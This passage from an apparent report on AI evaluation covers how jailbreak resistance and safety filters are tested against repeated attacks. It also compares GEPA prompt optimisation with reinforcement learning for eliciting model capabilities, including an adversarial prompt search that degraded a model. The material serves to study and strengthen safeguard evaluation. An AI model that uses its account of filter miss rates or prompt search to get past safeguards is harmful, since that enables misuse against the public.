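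OpenAI describes what a model can do in a Capabilities Report and what stops people from using it to cause harm in a separate Safeguards Report. The *Preparedness Framework* lists three claims about malicious users that a developer could make in the Safeguards Report: that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring stops misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, and that the people with access are trustworthy. Each claim needs its own evidence. To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI gives an automated attacker n attempts against Astra and counts the defence as successful only if all n fail. The result shows how resistance declines with more attempts, which a helpful-only test cannot measure.

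OpenAI released Astra despite its "Critical" rating in cybersecurity because it judged the safeguards sufficient. To limit biological misuse, it also relies on several layers of safeguards, which it describes as refusals, blocks and bans. It worries less about one harmful answer getting through because it assumes an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. The score of a helpful-only version, tested without filters, does not reflect any of this, or the harm people could do by combining the model with other models.

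A hypothetical example shows how much repeated checks could matter. Suppose an attacker needs help in 20 separate exchanges and a single blocked exchange leads to a permanent ban. If the filter has an independent 92% chance of missing each exchange, the lowest rate that Zhu and colleagues measured for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the attacker would finish about 19% of the time. If the filter misses every exchange, the highest rate they measured, the attacker always finishes and repeated checks make no difference.

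Even that highest rate is uncertain because it comes from only 25 prompts. With 95% confidence, a filter that missed all 25 could still block up to 11% of such exchanges, and at that rate the attacker would finish only about 9% of the time. Real attackers may do better, since a block does not always lead to a ban and a banned user can open another account. The same helpful-only score can therefore correspond to very different levels of risk, and a developer needs a much larger test of the filters to tell which level applies.

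## Prompt optimisation compared with reinforcement learning

The clearest evidence that prompt search can outperform training comes from harmless tasks, where there are no refusals to remove. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt search with reinforcement learning on the same model, and prompt search scored higher on five of six tasks. On those five, the trained model's score would have been too low as an upper bound on prompting.

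### How GEPA finds a prompt

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) works on systems that call a language model one or more times, with a separate prompt for each job. A system that answers questions from Wikipedia might have one prompt for writing search queries and another for summarising the results. GEPA changes only the prompts. The user supplies simple starting prompts, two sets of training problems and a budget of rollouts, where a rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, including the scoring. The search then repeats four steps:

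1. Choose one candidate from the pool of prompts found so far.
2. Run the system on three problems from the first set. Save the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any text that the scoring produces, such as a compiler's error message.
3. Show a language model the current prompt, these records and the scores. Ask it to work out what went wrong and to write better instructions.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three problems. If the score has improved, add the prompt to the pool and score it on the whole second set. Otherwise discard it.

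When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the second set.

GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to improve next keeps the search varied. It keeps any prompt that is best on at least one problem, unless another prompt does at least as well on every problem and better on at least one. It chooses among the remaining prompts in proportion to the number of problems each one leads on. If prompt A solves the first two of three problems and prompt B solves only the third, GEPA would pick A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. A search that always improved the prompt with the best average would never return to B. On four tasks, GEPA's rule produced an average gain of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best prompt.

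The prompts GEPA produces can be detailed. In one system, the starting prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini was only an instruction to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version adds that the query should target documents the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

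GEPA also instructs the model that rewrites the prompts to include "niche and domain specific factual information" from the records. The resulting prompt may give the model new knowledge as well as draw out what it already knows, so it would not always count as "reasonable" under Greenblatt's definition of an ability that a model possesses. An attacker can still use such a prompt, and it counts towards B, the best score any prompt can reach.

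### Results on six tasks

For the comparison with reinforcement learning, Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and training favours those that beat the group's average. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

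where r̄ is the group's mean reward, σ is its standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Each training step used 12 attempts at each of four problems, so 500 steps took 24,000 rollouts. GEPA used far fewer.

| Task | What it tests | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
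| HotpotQA | Questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | Finding the articles needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Using an outside model without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | Obeying exact instructions about an answer's form | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
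| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA's average was about 6 points higher than GRPO's. Most of that gap comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's feedback identified the documents the system had not yet found. GRPO received only a numerical score, so GEPA had more to learn from in each attempt. The two mathematics results are less certain. GEPA led by less than one question on LiveBench-Math, and GRPO led by about two of the 30 problems on AIME-2025.

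Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, and raised its average score from 53.0 to 65.2. Using the unchanged prompts that GEPA found for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9 points. Someone with little access to a closed model could therefore do much of the prompt search on an open one.

### What GEPA's wins mean for the ceiling

GEPA's wins show that M, the score from one training run, fell below B. They don't contradict the proof that the best fine-tune scores at least as high as the best prompt, because F is a maximum over weights and prompts together and so already covers the original model with GEPA's prompts. Agrawal and colleagues also define their goal as the best combination of prompts and weights, but each of their two methods changes only the prompts or only the weights.

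The run trained only rank-16 LoRA matrices and stopped at 24,000 rollouts. According to the published settings, it also accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If the run's 500 steps are counted the same way, the weights changed only 25 times. A separate run that trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer left a similar gap, so LoRA alone does not explain the result.

Evaluators can also run only a limited number of rollouts. A team with a deadline could easily stop at 24,000, which is comparable to the 32,000 attempts in Greenblatt's expert iteration. The team's fine-tuned score would then be lower than the score someone else could reach with a few thousand rollouts and no access to the weights.

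The risk is probably greatest when a model is willing to do a task but doesn't know exactly what the task requires, because a page of instructions can supply that information. The original Llama model in Che's experiments may have been an example.

A search can also find weaknesses that people are unlikely to look for. When Agrawal and colleagues rewarded GEPA for making GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME-2025, it found a prompt that mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, because the model usually ended its response with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

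### Longer training runs

With more training, reinforcement learning can outperform prompt optimisation. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) compared GEPA, reinforcement learning and a combination of the two, again on Qwen3 8B. Agrawal is also a lead author on this study. In the combined method, GEPA finds several good prompts for the current weights, the model trains on those prompts for six steps of reinforcement learning, and GEPA then searches again.

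| Task | Before | GEPA alone | Reinforcement learning alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO (predicting what a program outputs) | 22.8% | 30.2% | 41.4% | 43.7% |
| HoVer-hard (a harder version of HoVer) | 2.6% | 10.1% | 19.7% | 22.9% |

The CodeIO results come from step 1,100, by which point reinforcement learning had used about 282,000 rollouts (256 per step), nearly 12 times as many as in the GEPA paper. The two studies also use different tasks and training algorithms, so the larger number of rollouts may not be the only reason the ranking of the two methods changed.

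Tiwari and colleagues also tried running GEPA once and then training the model with the best prompt held fixed. The final scores were 41.5% and 19.3%, about the same as reinforcement learning achieved with an ordinary prompt, so the optimised prompt gave the model only a head start. This is some of the best evidence that, at least on these two tasks, a long enough training run can teach a model what a good prompt supplies.

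Reinforcement learning may not get that far if the model never succeeds at the start, as with some of Greenblatt's locked models, because every advantage in GRPO is then zero. *P^2O* (2026), another method that combines GEPA with GRPO, is designed for this problem. When Tiwari's team used a puzzle that asks for a path between two points in a network, rewards from reinforcement learning alone stayed near zero for about 250 steps. The combined method began to earn rewards at around step 50, because feedback on where each path went wrong helped GEPA write prompts that solved a few puzzles. Evaluators who see a flat training curve could likewise look for a prompt that produces an occasional success, then train the model with that prompt in place.

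### Limits of the prompt search

Other studies from 2026 compared GEPA mainly with other ways of writing prompts, so they neither confirm nor refute its advantage over reinforcement learning. They show that GEPA's results depend heavily on the budget and the task.

*How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) ran GEPA on GPT-OSS-20B. With a budget of 250 calls, 15 of 21 runs returned the starting prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5% did, and the average score was 4.8 points higher. An evaluator who ran only the 250-call search could easily have concluded that better prompts made no difference to this model.

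Even a successful search may miss a better prompt. In *ESPO* (2026), a newer optimiser averaged 74.7% across seven datasets, compared with 70.9% for GEPA from the same deliberately poor starting prompt. *MAGE* (2026) gave its optimisers just 30 training examples. On a mathematics task, a fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 70.0%, higher than any of the optimisers that learn by criticising their own attempts. The study attributes GEPA's weakness there to overfitting, since a few similar failures can push the prompt towards a strategy that doesn't work on new problems. *p1* (2026) reports that GEPA also tended to memorise on varied reasoning tasks, where it barely improved on the original model, although GEPA did well on IFBench.

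Some of the gain from an optimised prompt may also come from better-formatted answers rather than greater skill. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's exact-match score on 250 mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Part of the improvement came from instructions about format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which made answers that had narrowly failed to match the reference answer match it. The result is statistically significant but comes from a single optimisation run. Such gains favour the prompt in comparisons like Che's, where only the prompt attacks could adapt to the test's format.

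### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A model can also use new information more flexibly after reading it in a prompt than after training on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts both ways and tested what it could infer from them (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025).

One dataset describes fictional celebrities. A training sentence might state that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test prompts the model with the description and measures which of four names it assigns the highest probability. The answer follows directly from the training sentence, but the name comes before the description there and has to come after it in the test.

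With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model answered almost every question correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, it got almost none right, while the untrained model performed at about the level of chance. Fine-tuning did worse than chance because the training data also included other celebrities whose names came last in some sentences. The model had learned to produce those names after a description but had never had to produce "Daphne Barrington" there, so it chose the other names whatever the description was.

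Lampinen and colleagues closed the gap by adding to the training data. They had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training sentences, then fine-tuned on these together with the originals. Fine-tuning then reached about the same accuracy as the prompt, and it often did better on a richer dataset about categories and their properties. The weights could therefore hold the facts in a usable form, but fine-tuning on the original sentences alone had not made them do so.

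The study used one model and mostly nonsense words, and plain fine-tuning produced some correct reversals when other facts in the dataset supported the same answer. A follow-up, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), again found that plain fine-tuning failed on the celebrity reversals, even with 16 attempts per question. Training the model to reason before it answered helped somewhat, but putting the facts in the prompt still worked best. Adding inferences to the training data did not help with new knowledge structures, so evaluators would have to write out the consequences of the specific documents they use.

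These experiments used facts the model had never seen, so they don't show that fine-tuning is bad at eliciting knowledge the model already has. They matter when an attacker can paste documents into a prompt, because an evaluator who fine-tunes the model on the same documents and then asks about the facts in reverse may underestimate what that attacker could do.

### Skills that training damages

Prompts don't change the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Fine-tuning can therefore raise the reward on the training problems while making the model worse at another skill, and a realistic test may require that skill too.

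In a made-up example, a task requires the model to know a fact and then use a tool correctly. The original model knows the fact 50% of the time and uses the tool correctly 90% of the time. If the two are independent, it succeeds on 45% of tasks. Training raises the first figure to 60% but lowers the second to 70%, so the success rate falls to 42% even though the model knows more. Something similar may have happened when Taylor's team trained models to stop refusing and most of the models' test scores fell.

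The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved a model from the original, and is zero when both give every next token the same probability. At equal reward, the combined method in Tiwari's study led to up to 70% less divergence than reinforcement learning alone, because the prompts supplied part of what the weights would otherwise have had to learn.

Training can also make a model harder to train again. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on HoVer-hard after it had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its accuracy dropped to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step run, even though the original model could learn the task. A model first trained on physics reached 19.9%, so the damage depends on the earlier training.

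This could mislead evaluators who train in stages, for example by removing refusals first and then training a skill. If the first stage has made the model hard to train, the second will produce a flat curve that looks like a lack of ability. A separate run of the second stage, starting from the released weights, would help to distinguish a lack of ability from damage done by the first stage.

Saving checkpoints doesn't always prevent training from lowering a model's score. In the GEPA paper, GRPO left the model one point below its starting score on IFBench, despite validation monitoring to allow early stopping. The validation set used the same kinds of instruction as the training data, while the test used new ones. One point is about three answers out of 294, so this drop may be noise. Prompt search can also lower scores. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of different candidate prompts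 scored 28.2 on IFBench, nearly 9 points below the starting prompt. The original model with its original prompt should therefore stay among the candidates.

### Searching for prompts on both models

Trying known prompts on the tuned model is only part of the remedy. Evaluators should also run a separate prompt search on each model and report the highest score. If T₀ is the set of prompts tried on the original weights w₀, and T₁ the set tried on the tuned weights w₁, the reported value is

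max { max over p in T₀ of s(p, w₀), max over p in T₁ of s(p, w₁) }.

Searching for a prompt on the tuned model can make a large difference. Tiwari and colleagues took the weights and prompts from their combined method and tested each separately on HoVer-hard. The trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, and the original weights with the optimised prompt scored 10.6%. The trained weights and optimised prompt together scored 21.2%. An evaluator who tested only the separate changes would have reported 11.6%, little more than half the combined score.

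With a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the original model, the trained weights scored 17.9% instead of 21.2%. A fresh prompt search also raised the score of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from 16.4% to 19.3%.

Both models should get the same search effort, or the comparison will partly measure which one the evaluators worked harder on. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) applies this principle to different ways of organising calls to a model. Within each benchmark, it gives every method the same 100 training problems and the same maximum GEPA budget. Where GEPA failed to improve a starting prompt that was already close to perfect, the researchers used a slightly better one written by hand.

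The extra compute is modest. GEPA's searches on Qwen3 8B used an average of 3,936 rollouts, so two searches would take about 7,900, roughly a third of the number used in the GRPO run.
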